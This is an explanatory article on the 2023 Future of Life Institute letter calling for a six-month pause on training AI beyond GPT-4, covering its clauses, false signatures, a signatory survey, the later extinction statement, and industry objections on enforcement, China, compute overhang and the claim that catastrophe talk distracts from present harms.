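# Industry criticism of AI existential-risk advocacy and the 2023 call for a six-month pause

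## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and who signed it?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter about the speed at which companies develop artificial intelligence (AI), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technologies. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI had announced it two weeks earlier, as Kelly noted in *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (2023). Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but the laboratories did not pause.

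Many people who build, sell or fund AI rejected the proposal, and they objected to much more than the six-month pause. They argued that talk of human extinction was speculative, drew attention away from practical risks, and served the companies whose executives repeated it. Safety researchers disputed all three claims. The same argument resumed when new calls to slow down appeared in 2025 and 2026.

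### Terms and parties

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The definition includes a world where everyone survives but nobody can any longer overrule the machines that run it, so warnings about "loss of control" are also warnings about existential risk. Existential-risk advocacy is public work to persuade governments, companies or citizens that advanced AI poses such a risk and that they should act on it. Present harms are damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, fraud, misinformation and lost privacy.

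A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but stopped being one long ago. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run or modify it. The developer cannot recall the published copies.

In this dispute, "industry" means the laboratories that train frontier models, the makers of the chips they train on, the investors behind both, and the firms that sell applications built on the models. A pause would have delayed a laboratory's next model, while a firm selling software built on GPT-4 could have carried on as before. Some people in industry were among the letter's first signatories, including Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor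 Leahy, who ran the AI laboratory Conjecture (Kahn, 2023).

Academic researchers in AI ethics also criticized the letter, and some of their criticisms could have come from industry executives. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it "dripping with #Aihype" (Vice, *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*). Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said that a focus on long-term risks distracts from enforcement now (AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that the letter helps the companies it is supposed to restrain.

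These critics wanted more control over AI companies, starting with products already on the market. Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, suggested to Vice that lawmakers require transparency about training data and decide where and when firms may use language models. Someone who thinks AI needs few rules can use the same word, "distraction", to argue for less control. The camps also overlap, since Luccioni worked in industry.

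### The letter, clause by clause

The letter is about 600 words long. Its premise is that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity", and a footnote to that sentence cites twelve works. They are an odd mix, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far cleverer than people, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper in which Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and one other co-author warned about the rush to build ever larger language models.

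Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut all objected to the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The letter cited a paper by Dori-Hacohen about AI already in use, which she thought could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that citing an author claims the author's support only for the sentence containing the citation. Bender disputed even that, writing that the harms in her paper "have never been about 'too powerful AI'" but about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and to nature.

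The letter follows this premise with four rhetorical questions about what people should allow. One is about machine-made propaganda, which was already causing harm, and another is about automating all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The other two are about existential risk: nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber and replace humans, and the loss of control over civilisation. The letter never uses the word "extinction", and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in the footnotes. People who remember the letter as a prediction of human extinction are probably remembering the coverage, or the later statement that did use the word.

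The drafters then wrote that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders". This point about who decides does not depend on any forecast, so a reader could accept it while thinking that no machine will ever escape human control.

*Why They're Worried*, a study of the signatories by Struckman and Kupiec (2023), identifies one sentence, set in bold type, as the letter's thesis. According to that sentence, developers should build powerful AI systems only when "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks are manageable. The drafters added that this confidence must grow with the size of a system's potential effects. Read literally, this is a rule with no end date, and it demands far more than a six-month pause. The drafters did not explain how to measure the confidence or who "we" are.

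The drafters quoted OpenAI to show that the laboratories were already familiar with the idea. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase the computation used for new models. The drafters responded, "We agree. That point is now." Their stated disagreement with OpenAI was therefore only about timing.

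The letter then calls on "all AI labs" to immediately pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". Nearly every word of this request narrows or broadens its scope.

The pause would have covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Laboratories could have kept selling GPT-4, and everyone else could have kept building with it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), a live document published two days after the letter, states that the pause would not halt AI research in general or require products to be withdrawn, and that it would affect "a very small pool of actors". Gebru found this limit ironic, writing that the institute wanted to stop models more powerful than GPT-4 while failing to address the many concerns about GPT-4 itself.

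The words "at least" make six months a minimum, and the letter does not say what would end the pause. In the FAQ, the institute conceded that the governance work it had in mind would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but it also answered concerns about foreign competitors by saying that six months is too short for them to catch up. A six-month pause would therefore leave most of the work undone, and the reassurance about competitors would not apply to a pause long enough to finish it.

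The vaguest part of the request is "more powerful than GPT-4." Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what would count. The institute answered that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for the power of the resulting system, so a pause could, for example, apply to runs above some threshold. It did not propose a number. A developer can tell before a run starts whether a compute limit applies, but a laboratory that found a more efficient way of training could build a stronger model without exceeding the limit.

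The drafters also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", with all key actors taking part, because they believed the laboratories were in a race. In a race, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind those that continue, so none has a reason to stop first, even if all would prefer a slower pace. The institute wrote in the FAQ that it believed the laboratories themselves would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to go on. A joint commitment removes that pressure only if each participant can check on the others. The letter does not specify who would do the checking or how an outsider would detect a secret training run, and it does not list the key actors.

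The letter said that if the laboratories could not arrange such a pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". This fallback would replace a voluntary agreement among a few companies with a state prohibition. The letter did not name a government or a legal power, or define "quickly". Much of the later dispute was about this fallback, since the companies showed no sign of agreeing among themselves.

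During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, which outside specialists would audit. Systems that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law, where it is the highest standard of proof. The supporting footnote cites an OECD principle that AI systems should "not pose unreasonable safety risk", which tolerates reasonable risks. The letter's wording requires developers to prove safety, and it is hard to see how anyone could have met that standard with the testing methods of 2023.

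Two further lists fill out the programme. The drafters wanted research to make existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", where "interpretable" means that people can work out why a model gives the output it does and "aligned" means that it pursues the goals its designers intended. They wanted governments to have, at a minimum:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
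- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods that distinguish real content from synthetic content and help trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

Few of the measures on this list require a pause, and several, especially liability and watermarking, address present harms. The institute followed up on 12 April with a separate paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

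The drafters' precedents were human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. In its FAQ, the institute added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar most closely matches the letter's proposal because it ended in permission to proceed. However, it was an agreement among scientists, while the 2023 proposal required commercial rivals to withhold products from each other's customers.

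### The release and the false signatures

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but was released a week later. DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) dates the release to Wednesday, 29 March, and Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote on 30 March that the letter had come out the day before. Vice says it came out on Tuesday, 28 March. The institute counts from the date on the letter, and Aguirre (2024) marked the first anniversary on 22 March in *The Pause Letter*.

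Struckman and Kupiec write that weeks before publication, the institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures for signatures. It also gave the text to journalists under embargo. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo lifted, and people began adding names that were not their own.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates both appeared near the top of the list before the embargo lifted. Altman's name was startling because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told the journalist Brandon Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Altman's name came back after publication, apparently joined by the rapper Ja Rule's. Vice found that impostors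 had also signed for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and for Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta. The institute stopped displaying new signatures while its checks caught up and posted a notice that it had directly verified the names near the top. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that they did not trust any of the list.

The names that gave the letter its authority were real, and doubts about the signatures properly apply to the lesser-known names and therefore to the totals. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Elon Musk and Mostaque had signed, and Tegmark vouched for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio defended the letter at a press conference that week. The list also included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the politician Andrew Yang, the Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp, and some employees of Google DeepMind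 and Microsoft. Nobody from OpenAI signed, according to Vice.

Signatory totals vary a good deal. The first reports, including Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023), counted only the names displayed at the time.

| When | Signatures | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | more than 1,000 | Reuters |
| 29 March 2023 | more than 1,100 | Kahn |
| 30 March 2023 | more than 1,200 | Mathews |
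| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters |
| May 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| March 2024 | more than 30,000 | Aguirre |
| August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

Struckman and Kupiec give no source for their figure of 50,000 signatures. They may have counted every submission, including those the institute later discarded, but that is a guess. The institute's own figure of 31,810 is safer. The institute also claims in its FAQ that the signatories include more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, but nobody outside the institute seems to have checked those numbers.

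The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. Musk's role drew suspicion because he had co-founded and then left OpenAI, and because his foundation was a major donor to the institute. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* puts the foundation's 2021 contribution at about €3.5 million. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk did not help draft the letter.

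Some signatories qualified their support almost at once. Mostaque tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a well-known critic of AI companies, told Reuters that "the letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". The institute replied in its FAQ that signatories did not have to agree with every word.

### What the early signatories thought they were signing

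Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, tried to find out how widespread such reservations were. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, because they thought a message from another MIT address was more likely to get through. They sent 143 emails and received 37 responses (about 26%). They spoke to 21 people and collected the other responses through online forms. The respondents lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

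The longer form had twenty questions. Struckman and Kupiec asked why people had signed, what outcome they wanted, and what should happen next. Respondents then rated statements on a scale from 1 to 5: that the letter reflected their own thoughts, that the signatories were largely unified, that a moratorium was necessary, that a moratorium would happen, that artificial general intelligence (a system able to match people at almost any task) was likely within a lifetime, and that accidental misalignment was a greater concern than malicious use. It was sensible to ask separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, because respondents' answers on wanting a pause differed from their answers on expecting one.

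Struckman and Kupiec report that "almost none" of their respondents signed the letter with considerable hope for a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not thought it would stop the companies.

The group was split on whether a pause was desirable. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who works on neuroethics, thought it "a particularly wise decision" to step back, and the software developer Simon Mendelsohn wanted humanity to have time to prepare. Others did not want the pause they had signed for. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, research director at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

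They signed for other reasons. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, which is in line with the institute's own theory of the race. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought they, not a thousand signatures, would bring about change. Many hoped for public attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which technology leaders, including some from industry, said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

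A large majority of respondents did not share the apocalyptic outlook of parts of the letter. James Koppel, who had done research on programming tools at MIT, was one of the exceptions. He argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it carries even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind. Most respondents talked about misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, and the power of a few large companies. Winfield was angry about the pay and treatment of content moderators. Most raised job losses, and very few mentioned the environment. Many of these concerns were similar to those of the AI ethics researchers who were attacking the letter at the time.

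The two kinds of worry were not always clearly separate, however. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, was concerned about voice-cloning scams, but he also feared that AI could help produce toxic agents capable of killing large numbers of people, and he thought there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". Vardi declined to say whether doomsday was coming and wanted to deal with the "clear and present danger", so he set existential risk aside without rejecting it. MIT News quotes WIRED's summary of the study, that relatively few signatories worried about "a looming threat to humanity", which leaves open how many worried about a more distant one.

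The study was coursework for an MIT class in spring 2023 and did not go through peer review. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Only signatories were eligible, though at least one person quoted at length, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed. About three quarters of those approached did not take part, and people with MIT ties were more likely to be invited. The bias could run either way, because people with reservations may have welcomed a chance to explain themselves and committed supporters may have been keener to talk.

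Most of the conversations took place between 20 April and 8 May, when it was already clear that the laboratories were not stopping, so it was easy for participants to say they had never expected a pause.

So the study cannot show what share of the 31,810 signatories, or even of the first few hundred, feared extinction. But even a small sample is enough to show that some eminent people signed without fearing extinction and without expecting, or in some cases wanting, the pause. Supporters therefore cannot present the signature count as a vote for a moratorium, nor can critics assume that everyone who signed believed in runaway machines. The respondents did agree that development was going too fast and that the market alone should not set its pace.

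### From a pause to extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in California, published a much shorter text, the Statement on AI Risk. It is a single 22-word sentence arguing that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a par with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers of that scale. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed. Bengio signed both the statement and the pause letter, according to Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*.

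Many of the leading signatories of the 22-word statement had not signed the March letter. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) says Altman had criticized the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and notes that the new statement hardly contains more. The statement offers less to object to, since it sets no deadline or threshold, demands nothing of any company and contains nothing to verify. An executive could sign it and start a larger training run the next day without breaking a promise.

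The Center for AI Safety said it designed the May statement to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders, in remarks that Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reprints, and said it was a misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers". The statement is good evidence on that narrow point because everybody who signed it endorsed one explicit claim about extinction, whereas the March letter had combined the loss of civilisation with propaganda and job losses.

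The heads of the largest laboratories had mostly been the people the March letter asked to stop. When some of them issued the May warning themselves while their companies kept training models, they drew a new line of criticism. Bender compared them to villains who shout "Look a monster!" to distract from their own practices, which she said included data theft and the scaling of biases. Goudarzi asked why anyone with such grave fears about a technology would release it and keep improving it.

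## Why did industry leaders reject a six-month pause?

Some industry leaders took the danger of AI seriously and still thought the pause was a bad policy. Altman rejected it in April 2023 but signed the extinction statement in May. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also rejected it, although he thought that concerns about AI "could be understated" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*).

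Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun rejected both the proposed pause and the fear behind it. They made the fullest case against the pause in an online discussion in early April, which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat. Ng, who is known for his early work on deep learning and runs the computer vision company Landing AI, had already called the moratorium a "terrible idea" on Twitter, Kahn reported. LeCun is the Meta scientist whose name an impostor had added to the letter.

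### Products, benefits and future designs

LeCun wanted governments to regulate products, not research. He compared AI with drugs, cars and aircraft, which regulators check before or during public use. He called delaying research "a new wave of obscurantism" because it would cut off the knowledge engineers need to make the technology safer. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, an audience member asked what would justify a pause, and LeCun answered that if a small trial showed real harm, the company should stop deploying that product, but nobody should ban AI research as a whole. The first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and manufacturers fixed those faults as they discovered them.

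Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whom the institute consulted on the letter, said in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that there was "a lot of misunderstanding" about it, such as the idea that it would ban AI research. The text supports him, since it covers only training runs beyond GPT-4. LeCun also blurred his own distinction between research and product development when he said later in the discussion that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development. If so, the pause would mainly have stopped product development, which he was willing to let governments regulate where it endangers the public.

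He could still say that regulators should act when a company releases a model, not when it trains one. This disagreement depends on whether the first harm will be small and reversible. Ng thought it would be, because a government can order companies to shut down their servers, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus. But a shutdown order works only while the model stays on the company's servers. LeCun expected useful language models to run on modest hardware before long, possibly on phones, and shutting down a data centre would not stop those copies.

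Ng made one exception to LeCun's rule about research. He thought the biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had been right to contain some DNA experiments, because a new pathogen could plausibly have escaped from a laboratory. But he saw no realistic way for an AI to escape human control in the coming decades, or maybe centuries. The Future of Life Institute also cited Asilomar, arguing that pausing can build trust and speed up a field afterwards. Ng and the institute therefore agreed that a pause in research can be justified, but disagreed about how likely AI was to escape human control.

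LeCun cited the printing press as a historical example, saying that the Ottoman Empire stopped it and became an intellectual backwater. This is an argument against a lasting ban but has much less force against a six-month delay. LeCun also acknowledged that printing had contributed to a couple of centuries of religious war in Europe, but he judged its overall effect to be good.

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng also argued that a pause would do harm by withholding benefits. Ng cited education, healthcare and coaching, and said a model better than GPT-4 would improve all the applications people were building. (VentureBeat attributes these remarks to LeCun, but the transcript attributes them to Ng, who repeated the point in his newsletter.) Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with industry funding, likewise cited "enormous social and economic benefits"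 in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*.

Users would have kept GPT-4 and everything built on it, so a pause would have delayed only what the next generation added. That would still have been a real loss, since a patient who fell ill during the pause could have missed an earlier diagnosis that a better model would have made possible. Ng did not estimate the size of this loss, and LeCun expected most everyday use to rely on smaller and simpler models anyway.

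LeCun's other main argument was that he expected future AI systems to have new designs that would be much easier to control. GPT-4 is an autoregressive model, which means that it produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it. He accused some signatories of a lack of imagination for assuming that future systems would work the same way, and he compared safety work on human-level AI to designing seat belts before anyone has built a car. Ng added that AI developers had already made progress on control, since models trained to follow instructions were much less toxic than the raw language models of a few years earlier. He wanted more money and effort for safety research, which he thought more constructive than a blanket pause.

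But the letter was about the systems that laboratories were about to build, which were larger versions of the existing kind. A promise of better designs later does not show that the next model is safe. LeCun also said that scaling up autoregressive models would not produce human-level intelligence. If he was right, a limit on scaling would hardly delay the research he considered most important, and a pause would do less harm than he suggested. Laboratories would still have lost the commercial value of a better language model, but that is a smaller loss than "the progress of knowledge and science".

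### Who could have enforced it?

The companies that would have had to pause said little at first. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Kahn published his report on the day the letter came out. An Anthropic spokesperson told him it was helpful that people were beginning to debate different approaches to safety, but did not say whether the company would pause.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, answered two days later in a podcast interview. The host asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied, according to Mollman (2023) in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*. He saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. He also said that AI was too important not to regulate, and that the spirit of the letter was good. Gary Marcus had defended the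 letter to Reuters in almost the same words, but his remark did not address Pichai's question of what a company should do if its competitors keep training.

*‘It won’t solve the challenges’* (Pringle, 2023) reports that Bill Gates asked who could stop, whether every country would agree, and why they should stop at all. He also said that a pause would be complicated to enforce (Gulf News, *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't solve challenges*). Microsoft, which he co-founded, had just invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI, but his questions were still reasonable. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, complained to Axios that the letter contained "no literal proposals". Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, was also doubtful, saying that people talked about pulling the plug but she was not sure there was a single plug.

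Ng went further than Pichai. He agreed that a moratorium would need governments to step in, but thought that would be even worse. He said that having governments pause a technology they did not understand would be anti-competitive and "awful innovation policy". The letter's fallback of a government moratorium partly answers Pichai's objection, since a law could bind everyone, but it does not answer Ng's, because he would have opposed even a perfectly enforceable pause.

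A pause would probably have been easier to enforce than Gates and Ng made it sound, at least within one country. Only a few developers could have broken the compute limit that the institute suggested. *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis of what might follow such a limit, cites an estimate that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a firm can quickly rent enough chips for a run of about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of GPT-4's total. The major laboratories increasingly buy their own chips for clusters of tens of thousands, which takes about half a year. Chip makers and cloud companies would know who placed such large orders.

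The enforcement objection was sound in March 2023, because a laboratory that stopped could not check that its rivals had stopped too. Even when it is known who owns the chips, it is hard to tell what they are being used for, especially in another country. The letter proposed no inspectors or penalties. Later papers suggested ways to enforce a pause. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines technical controls on chips, a system for tracing them, and regulators with the power to act. That proposal still depends on political agreement that did not exist in 2023.

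### Rivals at home and in China

Schmidt's main reason was that a pause would "simply benefit China". Castro made the same argument, and wanted the United States and its allies to keep pursuing all branches of AI research. By their reasoning, a pause would reduce the American lead even if Chinese laboratories were not about to overtake American ones.

The institute replied that six months was not long enough for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by launching a powerful system that might be uncontrollable. The first point addresses the fear of being overtaken, but not the fear of a shrinking lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses mathematically, with a baseline in which the follower is six months behind the leader and has a catch-up time of twelve months. On those values, a leader that chose its moment well could pause alone for about a year before the follower overtook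 it. The lag and catch-up time were chosen as targets for the model, not measured from any developer in China, so the result is only an illustration. Still, it shows that a leader could stay ahead through a six-month pause but still lose some of its lead.

The second reply depends on how dangerous the next model is. Being first to build it matters a great deal if it is merely a better product with military uses, but is no advantage if it could escape control. Schmidt seems to have worried about both possibilities. He told the Australian Financial Review that companies might enter "a race to the bottom" and release systems without knowing what they were doing. But he expected any government response to be clumsy, so he wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails as soon as possible. This approach relies on the competing companies to slow themselves down, and it raises Pichai's question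 about what happens when others don't go along.

The limit would have treated domestic competitors unequally. A laboratory behind OpenAI could have kept training until it reached GPT-4's level, while OpenAI could not have trained anything stronger. The pause would therefore have narrowed OpenAI's lead even if every company had obeyed it. That may be a disadvantage, depending on one's view of the race, because a leader with several close rivals has less room to slow down later for safety. *Cruxes for overhang* raises this as a separate disadvantage of capping training.

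### Six months out of how many years?

Ng thought a six-month pause was too short to matter. He imagined that artificial general intelligence was 30 or 50 years away and could not see how a short pause at the start would help with the rest. In his newsletter, *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), he wrote that the pause would slow valuable innovation and do little good. These two objections are consistent if the benefits are close and the dangers are far away.

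The argument therefore depends on his timeline. Six months is 1% of 50 years but 10% of five years. Someone who expected dangerous systems soon would value the time much more, although its value would still depend on how people used it. The institute, whose own programme needed longer than six months, hoped that a pause would help "channel the political will". As evidence, it noted that UNESCO was already using the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics. But UNESCO did so while the laboratories were still training, which shows that the publicity was useful but is little evidence of what a pause would add.

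Altman gave another reason to doubt that six months would achieve much. In mid-April he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". He said that an earlier version of the letter had claimed otherwise, and that in that sense it was "sort of silly", Gizmodo reported. If he was right, a six-month pause would have delayed OpenAI's next big model by little or nothing.

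Altman agreed with parts of the letter's thrust but thought it was the wrong way to address the issue, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*. He also said that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues and that the letter had "totally left out", as The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reported. A limit on new training would not have covered that work. This is a good objection to the letter, but it is an argument for wider controls, and Altman was not asking for those to take the form of a pause.

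### The build-up of computing power

Some people who worry about existential risk oppose a pause because AI could advance abruptly when it ends. Laboratories improve their models partly by using more computation. Factories could keep making chips during a ban on large training runs, so unused computing power could build up, which AI researchers call an overhang. When the ban ended, a laboratory could start a much larger run than any before, and society would face a far stronger model without having had time to learn from intermediate ones.

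Suppose the computation available for the largest training run grows fivefold every year, at a steady rate that continues during the pause. After six months, laboratories would restart with about 2.2 times the computation they had when they stopped, because two half-year increases of that size multiply to about five.

What happens next depends on whether they can use all of it at once. The table gives the size of the largest run as a multiple of its size when the pause began.

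| Months since the pause began | No pause | Pause, then full catch-up | Pause, then growth at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.2 | jumps from 1 to 2.2 | 1 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 5 |
| 24 | 25 | 25 | 11.2 |

A laboratory that fully catches up after the pause makes a sudden jump and has no lasting delay, while one that resumes growth at the old rate makes no jump and stays six months behind where it would have been. *Cruxes for overhang* describes both extremes and places the truth somewhere in between, without specifying where.

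To catch up fully after a pause, laboratories would need more than a stock of chips. Engineers learn from each large training run how to carry out the next, so skipping a size makes the next run harder. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that drives progress. Chip makers would invest less in new hardware and factories, laboratories would spend less on research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. On this view, much of the growth lost to a pause would never happen, so the laboratories would have less to catch up on.

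Several readers disagreed in the comments, arguing that people would still want chips to run existing models and that researchers would still find ways to get more out of the same hardware. One calculated the effect of a three-year pause by multiplying a 64-fold gain from cheaper and better chips, an equal gain from algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending, for a total factor of about 32,000. The same rates over six months give a factor of only about 5.7, close to one ordinary year of growth in the table.

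If the pause lasted only six months, the letter's minimum, I expect the readers would be mostly right about supply, and the effect would be small anyway.

 

Buyers of large clusters order their chips about half a year ahead, so many of the chips arriving at the end of a six-month pause would have been ordered before it began. But at fivefold annual growth in training compute, six months adds a factor of about 2.2, which is not large by the standards of the field. A laboratory that trains a new flagship model every two years increases its compute 25-fold each time without any pause. Waiting another six months would make the increase about 56-fold.

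A pause delays some milestones even if a laboratory later catches up fully. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI, includes a laboratory that pauses while its computing power grows. The laboratory reaches its first milestone after the pause late by the full length of the pause, because it could not start on it any sooner, and makes up time only on later milestones. In the table, a run 1.1 times the original size would have been possible within the first month, but the pause delays it until month six. The faster growth afterwards could add danger if risk rises more than in proportion to speed, as people who fear an overhang must assume.

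Nobody knows whether AI would grow extremely fast after a pause, so *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for past cases of catch-up growth. *Cruxes for overhang* doubts that a close parallel exists. The same analysis recommends planning for the end of any limit, for example by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety tests of each large training run. The 2023 letter had no such plan, so its pause could have ended in a rush to restart.

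### Would a longer pause have been better?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI as an extinction risk, argued by contrast that the letter did not go nearly far enough, in a Time essay published at about the same time. *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, summarizes the essay as a call for developers to stop scaling AI entirely until researchers had worked out how to align it. Yudkowsky accepted that this might take force, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

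His proposal for an open-ended shutdown avoids some of the objections. It could not be criticized as too short, and Altman's point about GPT-5 would not apply, since the ban would still be in place when OpenAI was ready to train it. The complaints about the missing threshold and restart plan apply only to the letter, and better drafting could have addressed them.

The objection about China applies to any pause that some capable country refuses to join. A worldwide ban would remove the objection only if it were enforced, and enforcement gets harder with time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months to under six after two years of full compliance, because computing power keeps growing. Inspectors would then have half as long to detect cheating. The possible jump when the pause ends also grows, from 2.2-fold after six months to 125-fold after three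 years at the rate in the table, unless the limit covers chip production or is lifted gradually.

The benefits lost during an effective pause are an argument against it, and they increase with its length. Ng thought the danger was too remote to justify even a six-month pause, while Yudkowsky thought it was so likely that it justified almost any delay. Better enforcement would not have narrowed their disagreement.

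## Does talk of catastrophe crowd out practical risk work?

Ng rejected the pause mainly because he thought the danger was remote. The distraction argument adds that attention to existential risk reduces attention, money or legislation for present harms and practical safety work. A person can accept this and still think an AI catastrophe is possible, because the argument concerns the effects of the warnings, not their truth. Since many mistaken beliefs do no harm, someone who thinks catastrophe is impossible still has to show that the warnings take something away from other work.

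### Four kinds of displacement

Critics who call talk of catastrophe a distraction make at least four different claims: that the public worries less about present harms, that money and talented people go elsewhere, that legislators run out of time, and that engineers neglect testing and safeguards. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that doomsday talk "sells too well", so misinformation, lost privacy and the displacement of creative work look inconsequential beside human annihilation. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, similarly said in June 2023 that debating extinction all the time was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use of our time’*).

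Hopeful forecasts could have the same effect. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a pessimistic scenario, in which the threat of extinction or subjugation dwarfs every other problem, and an optimistic one, in which a superintelligent system solves the other problems. If AI is going to deliver commercial fusion power, for example, environmental policy can seem less urgent. Gomez and the other industry critics quoted here object only to the pessimistic forecasts.

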